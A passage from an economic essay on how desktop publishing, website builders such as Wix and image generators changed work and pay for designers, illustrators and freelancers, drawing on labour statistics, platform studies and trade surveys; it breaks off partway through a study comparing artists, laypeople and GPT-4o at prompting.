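A quicker union might have kept the photographic typesetting shops. I doubt that any union could have kept the work after that.

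Its strength came from typesetting being a separate stage that every publisher had to pay for. That stage disappeared once a writer's or designer's keystrokes produced the finished type, and the customers' own employees did the work.

### More designers, but flat pay for most

By Webb's count, the number of people working in graphic design firms or freelancing nearly tripled, from 56,000 in 1987 to 163,000. Freelancers made up four-fifths of the increase. The 1987 figure is unreliable because the government had no separate category for graphic design firms and many designers called themselves illustrators. Webb credited desktop publishing with much of the growth because it made content cheaper to produce, but the web arrived in the same period and also created work for designers.

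Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, explains why the work went to designers and not to typesetters with better equipment. Previously, the designer marked corrections and sent the page back to the typesetter to redo, sometimes several times. On a screen, the designer could make a change and see the result at once, so it was cheaper for the designer to do the typesetting as well.

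In his model, the occupation without the new tool loses jobs if the elasticity of substitution between the two occupations is higher than the elasticity of demand for the product, meaning that employers can swap one occupation for the other more easily than lower prices bring in extra sales. Typesetters can therefore lose jobs even when demand for printed pages is elastic, as the moving-up argument requires, because other workers make the extra pages.

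Bessen tested this on 317 American occupations between 1980 and 2013. Employment in an occupation with average computer use grew about 1.7% a year faster than in one that used no computers. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers, which cut the net gain to about 0.45% a year. These are correlations, and the data leave out self-employed people, who made up most of the new designers in Webb's figures.

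Bessen, who is optimistic about automation, found that of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only elevator operators had disappeared mainly because of automation by 2010. But a trade can lose most of its workers without disappearing.

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that the median designer's wage had been stagnant for the 30 years that desktop publishing had existed. The top 10% earned six-figure salaries or high hourly rates as freelancers, and the gap between them and the median had grown sharply. He attributes this to a lack of training in new skills. Design moved to the web and then to phones, while most schools still taught print and employers were reluctant to train people who might leave. The best designers taught themselves the new skills.

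In his 2016 model, this can widen the pay gap. Suppose, for illustration, that a page of layout sells for $18. One designer makes one page an hour and earns $18, while a faster one makes one and a half and earns $27. New software raises either designer's output by half, but keeping up with it costs $9 per hour worked, in courses and unpaid evenings. As designers adopt it, competition pushes the price of a page down to $16.

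- The faster designer learns the software, makes 2.25 pages an hour and earns $36, or $27 after the cost of learning.
- The slower designer would make 1.5 pages with the software and keep $15 after the cost of learning, so she stays with her old methods and earns $16.

The gap in hourly pay has grown from $9 to $20. The faster designer looks a third richer in the wage statistics but is no better off, and the benefit has gone to customers through cheaper pages.

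Another explanation, from a response on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, is that fast-changing skills separate talented designers from the rest, in which case better schools would not help much. Median pay can also stay flat while established designers do well if many beginners join at low rates, and Bessen did not follow individual designers over time.

Competition for clients probably also used up some of the gain. CreativePro describes designers who came to pitches with mock-ups that looked almost finished and won jobs over rivals with marker sketches. The new mock-ups took far less time to make, but some designers used the time saved to make more of them. Clients began to complain about letter spacing before anyone had agreed on the idea.

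### Flyers, menus and wedding invitations

Office workers got the same software as designers. The typography magazine U&lc (1990) celebrated the "democratization of type" and noted that office workers around the world knew typefaces such as Bodoni and Garamond by name.

Designers lost their simplest commissions to desktop publishing. In a comment that Willison (2023) saved, Janne Moren recalled that flyers, restaurant menus, wedding invitations and price lists had been "bread and butter work for most designers". When people without design training began making these on computers, a large fraction of designers lost their main source of income. Moren added that the field still thrives, "but that simple work is gone forever". This is one person's recollection, without figures, but it is compatible with Webb's. The number of designers could grow because websites and more ambitious print work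 replaced the simple commissions.

Some of the new amateur flyers, like Murphy's bowling cartoon, took no work from designers. Others replaced paid design work, though not always efficiently. Bessen distinguishes automation, which reduces the labour a task needs, from self-service, which only changes who does the task and can increase the total labour. A secretary might spend all afternoon on a flyer that a designer could have finished in an hour, but her employer was already paying her salary and would have had to pay the designer extra.

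Secretaries and bookkeepers sent printers artwork made with little knowledge of the software or of design, and printers spent hundreds of unpaid hours helping them fix it. Ted Robison, quoted in Charlotte Mills Seligman's *A Profile in Print*, called it a "nightmare". Many printers eventually brought design and prepress staff in-house and began charging for the time. Amateur work thus created some paid work for professionals, but they were repairing layouts after the customer had already decided what the page should be.

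Moren does not say which designers had depended on menus and price lists for their income. Beginners probably relied on them most, since a restaurant will hire a designer with no reputation more readily than a bank will. Beginners then had to find their first clients among people whose jobs were too difficult for a secretary with PageMaker.

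## Website builders: Wix, Squarespace and WordPress

Websites replaced some of the simple print jobs that designers had lost to office workers, but they soon had do-it-yourself tools of their own.

### A bakery's website in 1998

Suppose a bakery wanted a website in 1998. Somebody had to register an address, rent space on a server (a computer that sends pages to visitors) and write the page in HTML, the code that tells a browser which text is a heading and where a picture goes. HTML then had no good way to put two things side by side, so designers laid out pages as invisible tables:

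`<tr><td width="150">Opening hours</td><td width="450">Fresh bread daily</td></tr>`

This row has two cells, 150 and 450 pixels wide, so the page is 600 pixels across and fitted the 640-pixel screens that many people still had. The designer copied the files to the server with a separate program and checked them in both leading browsers, which often displayed the same code differently. An order form needed its own small program. When the price of a loaf changed, somebody had to edit the file and copy it over again, so the bakery usually rang whoever had made the site.

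Smartphones added to designers' work. On a screen 320 pixels wide, the bakery's page either ran off the edge or shrank until it was too small to read. From about 2010 they wrote extra rules for narrow screens, for example to move the second column below the first.

Website builders took over nearly all of this work. WordPress appeared in 2003 as free software for blogs, Squarespace opened in 2004 and Wix in 2006. On Wix or Squarespace, the baker picks a template, replaces the photographs, types over the sample text and pays a subscription that includes the server. The template includes the layout rules for phones, and she can change the price of a loaf herself.

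The template's designer also does some of the creative direction by choosing the typeface, the spacing and what a visitor sees first. The baker still decides what to say and which template suits her, and many small businesses need no more direction than that.

WordPress takes more work, because somebody has to find a server, install a design and keep the software up to date, so professionals build many WordPress sites. In 2025 W3Techs, which surveys the software behind websites, put WordPress at about 43% of all websites, the online-shop builder Shopify at about 5%, Wix at about 4% and Squarespace at a little over 2%. Together these four ran more than half of all websites, but the share that people built without professional help was certainly smaller.

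### Was web design dead?

In his 2015 UX Magazine essay *Why Web Design Is Dead*, the designer Sergio Nouvel argued that templates had become good enough for most customers, that websites had settled into a few standard patterns, and that small businesses could make do with a Facebook page. He also pointed to The Grid, a start-up that was taking advance orders for websites that would design themselves. The Grid disappointed many buyers, but the rest of his argument was reasonable.

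Nouvel did not expect designers to disappear, though. He advised them to stop making pages and start designing whole products and services, so his essay is a version of the argument that creative workers will move up a level, even though its headline suggests they will become obsolete.

US employment figures fit his advice better than his headline. The 1999 list of occupations doesn't include web developers, so there is no clean "before" figure for comparison. The earliest usable figure is for 2012, the year before Wix went public. The 2012 data come from that period's edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the 2019 data from a later edition, and the 2025 data from the Bureau's *Web Developers and Digital Designers*, updated in August 2026.

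| | Jobs | Median pay | Usual qualification for entry | Growth projected over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (web developers) | 141,400 | $62,500 | Associate's degree | 20% |
| 2019 (web developers and digital designers) | 174,300 | $77,200 (2020) | Associate's degree | 8% |
| 2025 (web developers and digital designers) | 220,100 | $99,520 | Bachelor's degree | 5% |

The number of jobs rose by 26% between 2019 and 2025, when website builders were already widespread. The rise since 2012 is less certain because the bureau has since redefined the category. Pay rose by 29% between 2020 and 2025, slightly more than consumer prices, which rose by about a quarter.

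These figures show that builders did not eliminate the occupation, but they don't separate the effect of builders from the growth of the web. Over the same years, shops, banks and government offices moved much of their business online, which alone would have created a lot of work. Without builders, employment might have grown faster, or it might have grown more slowly if cheap sites led some businesses to want better ones.

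The bureau's current projection is the lowest of the three. It expects 11,300 more jobs by 2035, a rise of 5%, compared with 3% for all occupations. CareerFitter's *Web Developers* reproduces an earlier edition that projected 16% growth from 2022 to 2032. The bureau expects online shopping to keep creating work, but says better tools and AI may slow the growth, partly because they let people in other occupations do basic web development. Its record on this occupation is not very good. In 2019 it projected 14,000 additional jobs over ten years, but the occupation added about 46,000 in six.

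### Interfaces and shops

Since the bureau revised its list of occupations in 2018, it has counted web developers, who mainly build sites, separately from web and digital interface designers, who decide how a site or app looks and works. In 2025 there were 132,700 interface designers and 87,400 web developers. Median pay was $104,000 for the designers and $92,650 for the developers.

Both jobs mix direction and execution, since developers also meet clients and designers also build prototypes. But web designers, whose job is closer to deciding what a site should be, are the larger and better-paid group. Graphic designers, many of whom could in principle have moved into web design, earned a median of $62,960.

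These jobs are very different from building a bakery's website. More than a quarter of interface designers work in the information industry, which includes software companies and publishers, and others work for banks, insurers and wholesalers. A bank's app has to let customers move money, recover from mistakes and prove who they are, and no template shows how it should do that. Online shops also kept professionals busy, because templates cover only the simple cases and other shops need custom work to connect their stock, payments and deliveries.

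The work that left the profession was mostly plain sites for local businesses, with opening hours, a few photographs and a map. Nobody seems to have counted these jobs, and official figures are a poor guide to them. People who make such sites are often self-employed, and the bureau's pay figures leave out the self-employed, who hold 18% of web developers' jobs and 13% of interface designers'. Median pay would therefore not show a collapse in freelancers' fees for small sites.

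Entry probably became harder. The bureau listed an associate's degree, which usually takes two years, as the typical entry-level education for 2019, and now lists a bachelor's degree. Autor and Thompson's model would predict both this change and the higher wages for an occupation that has lost its simpler tasks. It would not predict the growth in jobs unless demand for websites grew enough to outweigh the effect. The bureau does say that people who can show good work may not need a particular degree, but beginners used to produce their first good work by making websites for small businesses such as cafés.

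### Professionals who build on Wix

If website builders had made professionals unnecessary, few professionals would be paying for them. Wix publishes relevant figures, reporting revenue from what it calls Partners separately from revenue from people who build their own sites. Squarespace stopped filing public accounts after the private-equity firm Permira bought it in October 2024, and WordPress is free software with no accounts of its own.

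Partners brought Wix $214 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Wix.com (WIX) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). AP (2026) reported total revenue of $563.1 million, so Partners' share was 38%. A year earlier it was a little over 37%, based on growth of 17% for Partners and 15% for the whole company.

Wix lets anyone make a website, but more than a third of its income comes through Partners, most of whom are agencies and freelancers who build sites for clients. Those clients could have bought the same subscription and built the sites themselves. They pay for direction and time, presumably because they don't want to spend their evenings choosing photographs and testing a booking form, or because they want someone else to be responsible if the site fails.

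Partners account for 38% of Wix's revenue, but the share from agencies and freelancers is somewhat lower, because Wix also counts companies that resell its products, such as the printing firm Vistaprint, as Partners. Professionals' share of the number of sites could be much smaller, since their clients probably buy more expensive plans and sell more through their sites than hobbyists do. The figure is good evidence that many professionals use Wix in their work, but it excludes the fees agencies charge for building sites, so it doesn't show whether professionals earn more than they did when they wrote the HTML by hand.

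In June 2026 Wix cut its forecast for the year, less than two weeks after announcing that it would lay off about 1,000 people, a fifth of its staff. CTech (2026) reported that Wix blamed the reorganisation and an unexpected slowdown in its Partners business in late May and early June. Ynetnews' *Wix cuts 2026 outlook less than two weeks after laying off 20%* (2026) adds that Wix had chosen to spend less on marketing Wix Studio, its version for professionals, and that investors were worried about AI tools that build websites automatically. The slowdown could mean that agencies had fewer clients, or that they were using something other than Wix for the same clients.

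### Templates and prompts

Wix's chief executive, Avishai Abrahami, told investors in August that some Partners were doing less on Wix and that many of those were doing more on Base44, a company Wix bought in 2025 (StatementDog, *Wix.com Ltd. (WIX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Base44's customers describe a website or an application in ordinary language, and a generative model writes it. Abrahami was also sure that some Partners had left for competitors similar to Base44.

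Choosing a template is different from generating a site, even if the results look alike to a visitor. A builder offers a limited number of templates, each designed by a person. The baker can look through them in an afternoon and see what she will get before she commits. Thousands of other businesses use the same template, so the builder's staff hear about most faults and can fix them for everyone. The template's designer also earned money from it, much as the programmers in Brooks's example earned money from ready-made payroll packages.

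Suppose the baker asks a model for "a warm website for a family bakery that takes cake orders until Thursday". The model writes new code for her alone. She hasn't specified what time orders close on Thursday, so the model picks one, and she may find out only when a customer gets no cake. Reading the code won't help her, because there is too much of it. Abrahami told investors that one prompt usually produces thousands of lines, and sometimes hundreds of thousands.

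He also said that Wix handles quality by training its own model for Base44 on what works better for its users, and that knowing which results are good and which are bad is a large part of the secret. This is a kind of direction, but Wix does it for its users as a whole, and only the baker judges the bakery's own site.

Generative AI gives an untrained person much more freedom than a template does, but also more ways to make mistakes. A client who has outgrown templates no longer has to hire a professional to get an unusual site, but may need one to find out, for example, why the site is losing orders.

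The builder companies now sell products at several points between the two. Squarespace's Blueprint AI asks about the business and assembles a site largely from ready-made sections, so the result is still close to a template. WordPress.com, Automattic's commercial hosting service, added a builder in April 2025 that makes a site from a conversation. Wix sells both Base44 and Harmony, which combines AI with drag-and-drop editing.

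Base44 is growing fast. *Wix Trims 2026 Free Cash Flow Margin Outlook to Near 16%* (EconoTimes, 2026) put its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) near $250 million in November 2026, about 11% of Wix's total revenue at the third quarter's rate. Until recently, the service cost Wix about as much to run as customers paid for it. In its August results, Wix (2026) expected Base44's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service) to rise from nearly zero at the start of the year to about 60% in the second half, so high computing costs won't necessarily push the price up.

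The effect on agencies matters most here, but the evidence is thin. Abrahami said Partners had told him they were happy to go from charging $1,000 for a website to charging $15,000 or $30,000 for an application. If that is typical, it strongly supports the argument that AI moves creative workers up a level. But Abrahami was talking to investors about a product he sells, and he was describing only Partners who had stayed. He added that agencies might do fewer but more expensive projects, and that the effect on Wix's income was "yet to be proven".

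An agency could earn enough from fewer projects while the trade as a whole has less work. An agency that used to sell thirty $1,000 websites a year can take in the same money from two $15,000 applications, and its other 28 clients can make their own sites with Harmony or a template. But other agencies are also looking for clients with $15,000 to spend, and a bakery is unlikely to be one. A freelancer who has only made $1,000 websites also has to persuade a much larger customer to trust her with something she has never built.

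## Image generators: illustrators, stock pictures and freelance commissions

Unlike the designers of website templates, the artists whose work trained an image generator seldom get anything when clients use it.

An illustration job usually begins with a brief from an art director, who commissions pictures for a publisher, magazine or advertising agency. The illustrator sends back a few rough sketches, the art director picks one and asks for changes, and the illustrator draws the final picture and licenses it for an agreed use. An image generator produces finished pictures without the sketch stage.

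Midjourney, one of the best-known image generators, appeared in July 2022. Economists have since measured how such tools affected an art-sharing site, freelance platforms and a stock-picture site, mostly by counting posts, job adverts and sales. Evidence on what illustrators and photographers earn comes largely from surveys, which are harder to trust.

### Pixiv after October 2022

Pixiv is a Japanese website where artists post illustrations and comics in anime and manga styles. The pictures are free to view, and artists use the site to find people who will pay for a monthly subscription to extra pictures or for a drawing made to order. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its subscription writing tool. The generator cost as little as $10 a month and was unusually good at anime and manga styles.

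Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, analysed about 10.5 million Pixiv posts from April 2021 to March 2023. They compared illustrators with comic artists because a comic needs the same character in the same clothes in every panel, and the generators of 2022 changed the details each time, even with the same prompt. In November 2022 AI pictures made up about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics. Both groups used the same site, and their output had moved together in the eight months before the generators launched, so a gap that opened just afterwards probably came from the generators.

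After the launch, illustrators already on the site posted 10.1% less than they would have if they had kept pace with the comic artists. The shortfall was 11.3% for pictures made without AI. The illustrators who posted the most cut back the most. Illustrators who used most of their posts to sell something, such as a subscription or a printed book, fell behind by 14.3%, and the rest by 9.4%.

That commercial gap, though, reflects both a cutback by commercial illustrators and a rise they missed out on. By the same calculation, commercial comic artists posted about 12% more after the launch, compared with hobbyist comic artists.

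Kim and colleagues found two reasons for the fall. One was that illustrations drew less attention. Pixiv's users bookmark pictures they like, and after the launch each illustration collected fewer new bookmarks relative to comics. An illustrator with fewer bookmarks has fewer potential paying subscribers.

The other factor was direct competition from AI images. Many Pixiv artists draw characters from existing series such as Pokémon or Naruto. To measure this competition, the researchers divided the number of AI posts for each series after the launch by the number of human posts before it, so a series with 1,000 human posts before and 500 AI posts after would score 0.5. Illustrators whose main series had a high score cut their posting more and lost more bookmarks.

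The comparison between series matters because artists might also post less in protest, or to keep their pictures away from AI companies. Kim and colleagues cite work by Peukert and others showing that photographers upload less when AI companies train on their pictures. But worry about training should deter Pokémon and Naruto illustrators about equally, so it can't easily explain why one group cut back more than the other.

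Only 0.49% of the illustrators already on Pixiv went on to post mostly AI pictures, although some others may have used AI for rough ideas, which the data would miss. Almost all the AI pictures came from newcomers. About 23,000 AI-using illustrators joined in the six months after the launch and posted some 15 pictures a month each, against 1.6 for an established illustrator. That comes to roughly 690,000 pictures. AI illustrations were nearly as popular as human ones, gathering about 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months, compared with about 75.

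Far more pictures appeared on Pixiv, but people other than the existing illustrators made the extra ones. The argument that AI moves creative workers up a level assumes that people who execute work will go on to direct it, and almost none of the illustrators on Pixiv tried. The study doesn't show whether they were unable or unwilling. The most exposed 15% did adapt in other ways. They avoided the descriptive tags that AI users favoured and drew characters from more series, which spread their risk but did not move them to higher-level work.

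Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, found that artists who adopted text-to-image AI produced more work over time and that other artists may rate the results more favourably, though the average picture became less novel in its subject matter. Higher output does not necessarily mean higher income, particularly if everybody's output rises.

The Pixiv data count posts, not paid jobs, and stop in March 2023, shortly before the site restricted mass uploads of AI pictures. The comic artists' protection may also have been temporary, because it depended on generators being bad at drawing the same character twice, and newer ones are much better at it. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reported that by 2026 British comic artists were telling the Association of Illustrators,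 a trade body, that they too had lost work to AI.

### Freelance platforms

Most illustrators on Pixiv are amateurs. But on freelance platforms such as Upwork, clients post jobs and independent workers bid for them, so a change in the number of jobs there is a change in paid work.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) summarises a study by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu of job adverts on one leading platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, adverts for writing and coding jobs that are easy to automate fell by 21% relative to more manual work. Adverts for image creation fell by 17% after the image generators arrived. If demand for illustrators' time were as elastic as the moving-up argument needs, adverts for image creation should have increased.

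Bidding for this work may feel harder than the 17% fall in jobs suggests. If the generators also bring in 20% more bidders, because people who can't draw can now offer pictures, there would be 31% fewer jobs per bidder.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou tracked freelancers on Upwork rather than job adverts. Freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT won about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less than they otherwise would have, and the researchers found similar effects after the release of image generators. Highly rated freelancers did no better than the rest, and Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, notes suggestive evidence that they did worst.

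This finding counts against the view that good judgement will protect the best people. If clients were paying for direction and getting the execution free from a machine, the most trusted freelancers should have gained on the others. They did not, possibly because they charge the most, so clients save the most by replacing them. Image generators may also have improved the work of middling freelancers enough that fewer clients saw a reason to pay for better. However, a five-star rating on Upwork is an imperfect measure of judgement, because it partly rewards answering messages and meeting deadlines, and a freelancer can earn one without ever deciding what a picture should be. The study also covers only the first months.

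Jing Liu and others also studied a freelance platform in 2023 and found no effect on image work. This finding and the other results could both be true for several reasons.

- They may have counted different things. Plenty of adverts never lead to a hire. If the clients who stopped advertising were mostly the ones who used to ask around and then hire nobody, adverts could fall by 17% while the number of finished jobs stayed the same.
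- Image generators came out one after another during 2022 and improved steadily, while ChatGPT arrived on a single day. A study that looks for a sudden break will find a gradual decline harder to see.
- "Image work" covers photo retouching, logos, technical drawing and 3D models as well as illustration, and early generators were useless for some of these. Mixing them together can hide a fall in one of them.

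The researchers also had to choose a comparison group, but freelancers move between groups. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, notes that Liu and colleagues saw many writers begin to bid for programming jobs because ChatGPT had made coding easier. Such moves increase competition in the trade that workers enter, so earnings there can fall even if clients post as many jobs as before. The 52 Nairobi freelancers Latif surveyed also reported stiffer competition, though the survey covered writing, transcription and web work, not pictures.

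Even the 17% is moderate for these platforms. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%. In Denmark, by contrast, the effects on pay and employment were below 1%. Clients on a freelance platform can stop buying at any time without dismissing anyone, so changes probably appear there early, and the effects on salaried illustrators may have been milder.

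### Logo contests and stock pictures

On some websites, a client posts a brief and a prize, many designers send in finished work, and only the winner gets paid. Lysyakov and Viswanathan studied one such site that introduced an automated system to make logos for the simpler contests. The system was cruder than today's image generators. Weaker designers left, and stronger ones moved to contests with more complex briefs.

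Of the studies of pictures, this one comes closest to supporting the moving-up argument, because designers did move to contests that were too complex for the machine. But those designers were already the better ones, and they were all competing for the same complex work. If 100 designers are competing for ten prizes and 50 more arrive, each one's chance of winning falls from 10% to under 7%. Clients with difficult briefs got more good designers to choose from, but the designers gained only if those clients also offered more contests or bigger prizes. The technology has also improved since then, so a contest that was too complex for a logo system a few years ago may not be now.

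On stock-picture sites, photographers and illustrators upload pictures they made without a brief and hope that somebody will pay to use them. Goldberg and Lam studied one such marketplace after it began to accept AI images. The number of images and total sales rose, while contributors who did not use AI left. Goldberg told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the results suggest AI images are substitutes for human-made ones. He and Lam still concluded that their findings did not support a ban on AI images, since customers benefited.

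Stock contributors had always chosen which pictures to make by judging what customers would want, but being good at this did not protect the ones who left. Their customers had never asked for a particular picture, so they had little to lose by taking a generated one. Sales grew, which suggests that customers respond well to more choice and lower prices, but other people did the extra work, as happened with typesetting in the 1980s.

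### What illustrators and photographers report

None of these studies followed people's incomes outside a single website. Professional associations have tried to find out more by asking their members and others in the trade.

In the Association of Illustrators' latest survey, published in autumn 2026, 46% of the 549 illustrators who answered had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. More than half had earned less from illustration over the past twelve months. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could say how much, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in the year, and nearly a quarter had lost £10,000 or more. These figures come from 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), which is based on a report in the trade magazine The Bookseller.

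The Association of Photographers, also British, has about 3,000 members, and roughly 600 answered its survey. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), 58% had lost work to AI, though their income had risen by 10% in a year. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* adds that the share had not changed since 2025, while the average reported loss had risen by 142% to £34,900. That rise deserves little weight because the losses totalled about £1 million, so only about 29 photographers can have given an amount, and a few large lost contracts would be enough to move the average.

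People choose whether to answer surveys like these, and those who have lost work have more reason to respond. The Association of Illustrators began its call for responses, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, with harms that some illustrators were already seeing, such as lower fees and imitation of their style. It explained that it would use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government. It also invited responses from illustrators whom AI had not affected, but they were surely less likely to spend ten minutes on the form.

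Self-selected answers can still put limits on how many people lost work. If 58% of the 600 photographers who answered lost work, that is 348 people. The other 2,400 members didn't answer, so the share of the whole membership that lost work is between 12%, if none of them did, and 92%, if all of them did. Even the lower figure is well above zero, so the problem goes beyond a few complaints. This assumes the photographers are right about why clients left, and clients don't always say. Nobody can work out a similar minimum for illustrators, because nobody knows how many saw the invitation.

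Year-to-year changes are somewhat more informative if similar people answer each time. The rise from 32% to 46% is large, but the question was whether illustrators had ever lost work to AI, so the share would go up even if losses were slowing. If the same people had answered both times, about a fifth of those who had not lost work to AI by 2025 would have lost some in the following year.

Of the illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work, compared with 36% of the others. For the overall figure to be 46%, the first group must have made up about 42% of respondents. If its share was smaller in 2025, some of the increase came from a change in who answered the survey.

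Japanese creators seem to have fared better, though the surveys asked different questions. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* covers a survey of about 300 of them, in which 22% had lost income in the past year because of generative AI, 9% had gained and 49% had seen no change. In another survey, by the Freelance League of Japan, about 12% had lost income, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. An illustrator who lost a book cover to AI but replaced it with another job would be counted as having lost work in the British survey, but could report no change in income in the Japanese one. The British photographers whose incomes rose may include many who replaced lost work in this way.

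Fees are falling for reasons besides AI. The Association of Illustrators also blamed a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets. One illustrator in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* recalled getting around £450 for a cover fifteen years ago and now receives offers of £350, about half as much after inflation. Most of those fifteen years came before anybody could generate a cover with AI.

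Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) screened respondents more carefully for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Most of the 378 participants had to provide evidence that they were professional artists, such as a portfolio, before receiving a personal link to the survey. The rest came through a professional convention or through artists the researchers trusted. Of these artists, 54% believed that generative AI had reduced their income and 43% were neutral, while 90% believed that it had reduced their opportunities to earn.

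Checking portfolios keeps out impostors but doesn't ensure that contented artists take part. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong negative views. Of their participants, 99% disliked generative AI and about 85% never used it in their work. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports that 58% of the 1,033 creatives surveyed by Envato, a company that sells to them, used AI every day. Both figures may be accurate for the people who answered, but neither gives the share of all illustrators who use AI.

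The artists' written comments are more useful than the percentages because they show where clients still refuse generated pictures. One illustrator's publishing clients enforced a ban on AI, while the same illustrator's advertising clients were much more relaxed. A scientific illustrator believed that art directors would blacklist anyone caught using it. Conventions where artists sell prints often exclude it, and one illustrator and printer had gained customers who wanted something handmade. The reasons companies gave, such as copyright and confidentiality, have little to do with the quality of the pictures. The amount of work these illustrators get depends on clients' rules, and a change in copyright law or fashion could quickly increase or reduce it.

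### Copying the generated picture

Many clients who generate a picture still hire an illustrator afterwards. In the Association of Illustrators' survey, 62% of respondents had received AI images in a brief or mood board, and 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. This is roughly the opposite of moving up a level, because the client has used a model to decide what the picture should look like and the illustrator carries out that decision.

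An AI picture from a client can help the illustrator, since it can be a clearer brief than a paragraph and may save a round of sketches. Lamia Siddiqua, a graphic designer in Bangladesh, told Hasan that clients now get an idea from AI and send it to her, and that she then has to redo it "in our own way", so she still has some say. But 31% of the illustrators reported that clients had pressed them to accept lower fees, and 27% that clients had pressed them to work to shorter deadlines. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that a third of artists faced shorter turnaround times, while most of the others noticed no change.

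Rajpal calls this a shift from producing work to validating it, and expects it to leave freelancers worse off. His main precedent is translation. As machine translation improved, agencies moved translators from writing to correcting the machine's drafts, and paid them less per text. Correcting can be harder than translating from scratch, because a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning is easy to miss, yet clients regard it as work almost anyone could do. Rajpal also fears that freelancers who spend their days on corrections will lose their skills, since they learn mainly through paid jobs and have no employer to train them, and that the machine will then improve until it needs no correction.

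He is arguing a position from two cases, translation and code. The last step of his argument is also easy to believe for pictures. Early image generators were notorious for drawing hands with six fingers, which somebody with a drawing tablet had to repair. Newer generators seldom need that repair, so a freelancer who specialised in it in 2023 has had to find other work. Corrections that depend on knowing the client, such as making a generated mascot fit the rest of a brand, should be needed for longer.

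Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025, most of whom were trying to move up a level. Eleven worked in design and media, and ten of those used generative AI. Across all trades, 21 used it, and 16 thought it was replacing freelance work. Most of those 16 believed it would replace beginners, people who didn't update their skills, or people in another trade, rather than themselves. One web developer thought designers and writers were in trouble but web work was safe.

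Some freelance designers have become faster. One said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can now make one in 15 minutes at most. But their competitors have become faster too, and clients know it. Sajjad Hossain, a former graphic designer, said freelancers he knew used to have an informal rule against making a logo for less than $5. Now people charge $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. At those prices, a designer has to sell about two to five times as many logos to earn the same money, and customers could make their own for free.

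Clients can get a lower price without using AI themselves. Israt Jahan, who does marketing on social media, said that when she asks why a client has offered less, the answer is "I can do this with AI, too". Hasan calls this an adoption bind, in which each freelancer takes up AI to stay ahead and all of them end up with lower prices. He presents it as a proposition to test and has no data on prices. Only three of the 30 participants raised the pressure on prices directly, and 25 of the 30 were students. Still, Bessen's designers faced the same mechanism when they learned to use page-layout software.

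There are signs that senior creative workers are getting better work. A developer told Hasan that one senior graphic designer can now do the work of four people. Amber Day, an art director quoted by Creative Boom, says her clients care more about message and voice than about drawing style now that anyone can copy a style. The moving-up argument holds for these people, but there seem to be fewer of them than of the designers they replace. In the Envato survey, where most respondents used AI daily, only one in four reported any financial gain from it. Envato sells to creatives, so it had no reason to understate that figure.

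Beginners have the least to gain. The developer who praised the senior designer also said that there were no junior positions any more. Hasan's participants thought AI had taken over banners, simple logos and short texts, which students can sell while they are still learning. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found signs of falling demand for novices in their review of online freelancing. Some beginners will change trades, as Sajjad Hossain did when logos stopped paying. He went into academic writing, although Demirci and her co-authors had measured a bigger fall in adverts for writing and coding than for image work.

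## An experiment: artists and untrained people using the same image generator

If an illustrator and her client both have an image generator, the client has a reason to pay her only if she gets better pictures out of it. The argument that creative workers will move up a level assumes that she does. The data from Pixiv and Upwork can't test this assumption, because nobody there gave trained and untrained people the same tool and the same job. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) gave the same tool and the same job to 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople.

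The artists had worked in visual art for 22 years on average, and the researchers found most of them through one co-author's personal contacts. The laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers matched them to the artists on education and on whether English was their first language. The matching mattered because prompts are written, and 47 of the 50 artists had a master's degree or a doctorate.

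Each participant worked on eight pictures. They tried to copy four as closely as possible, and for the other four they tried to produce something as different as possible in content and look. They had two minutes to write each prompt, using up to 30 words. The generator returned four versions, and they had 30 seconds to choose one. In the creative task, the researchers fixed the opening words of the prompt. A participant who saw a parked car might have to begin with "A photo of a gray classic Mini Cooper" and then make the image look different, for example by hiding the car or changing the style.

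### How the researchers scored the pictures

The researchers used CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers. Pictures with similar content or style get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the score, known as cosine similarity, measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. Two identical pictures score 1. With lists of only two numbers, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), each arrow has length 5, and the score is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96.

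Higher scores were better in the copying task, and lower scores were better in the creative task. The average artist scored about 0.9 on the copying task and 0.82 on the creative one. The researchers also gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, the same instructions and word limit, and it wrote ten prompts for each picture.

| | Copying | Creative task |
|---|---|---|
| Artists compared with laypeople | 0.03 better | 0.02 better |
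| GPT-4o compared with artists | no clear difference | 0.05 better |
| GPT-4o compared with laypeople | 0.04 better | 0.07 better |

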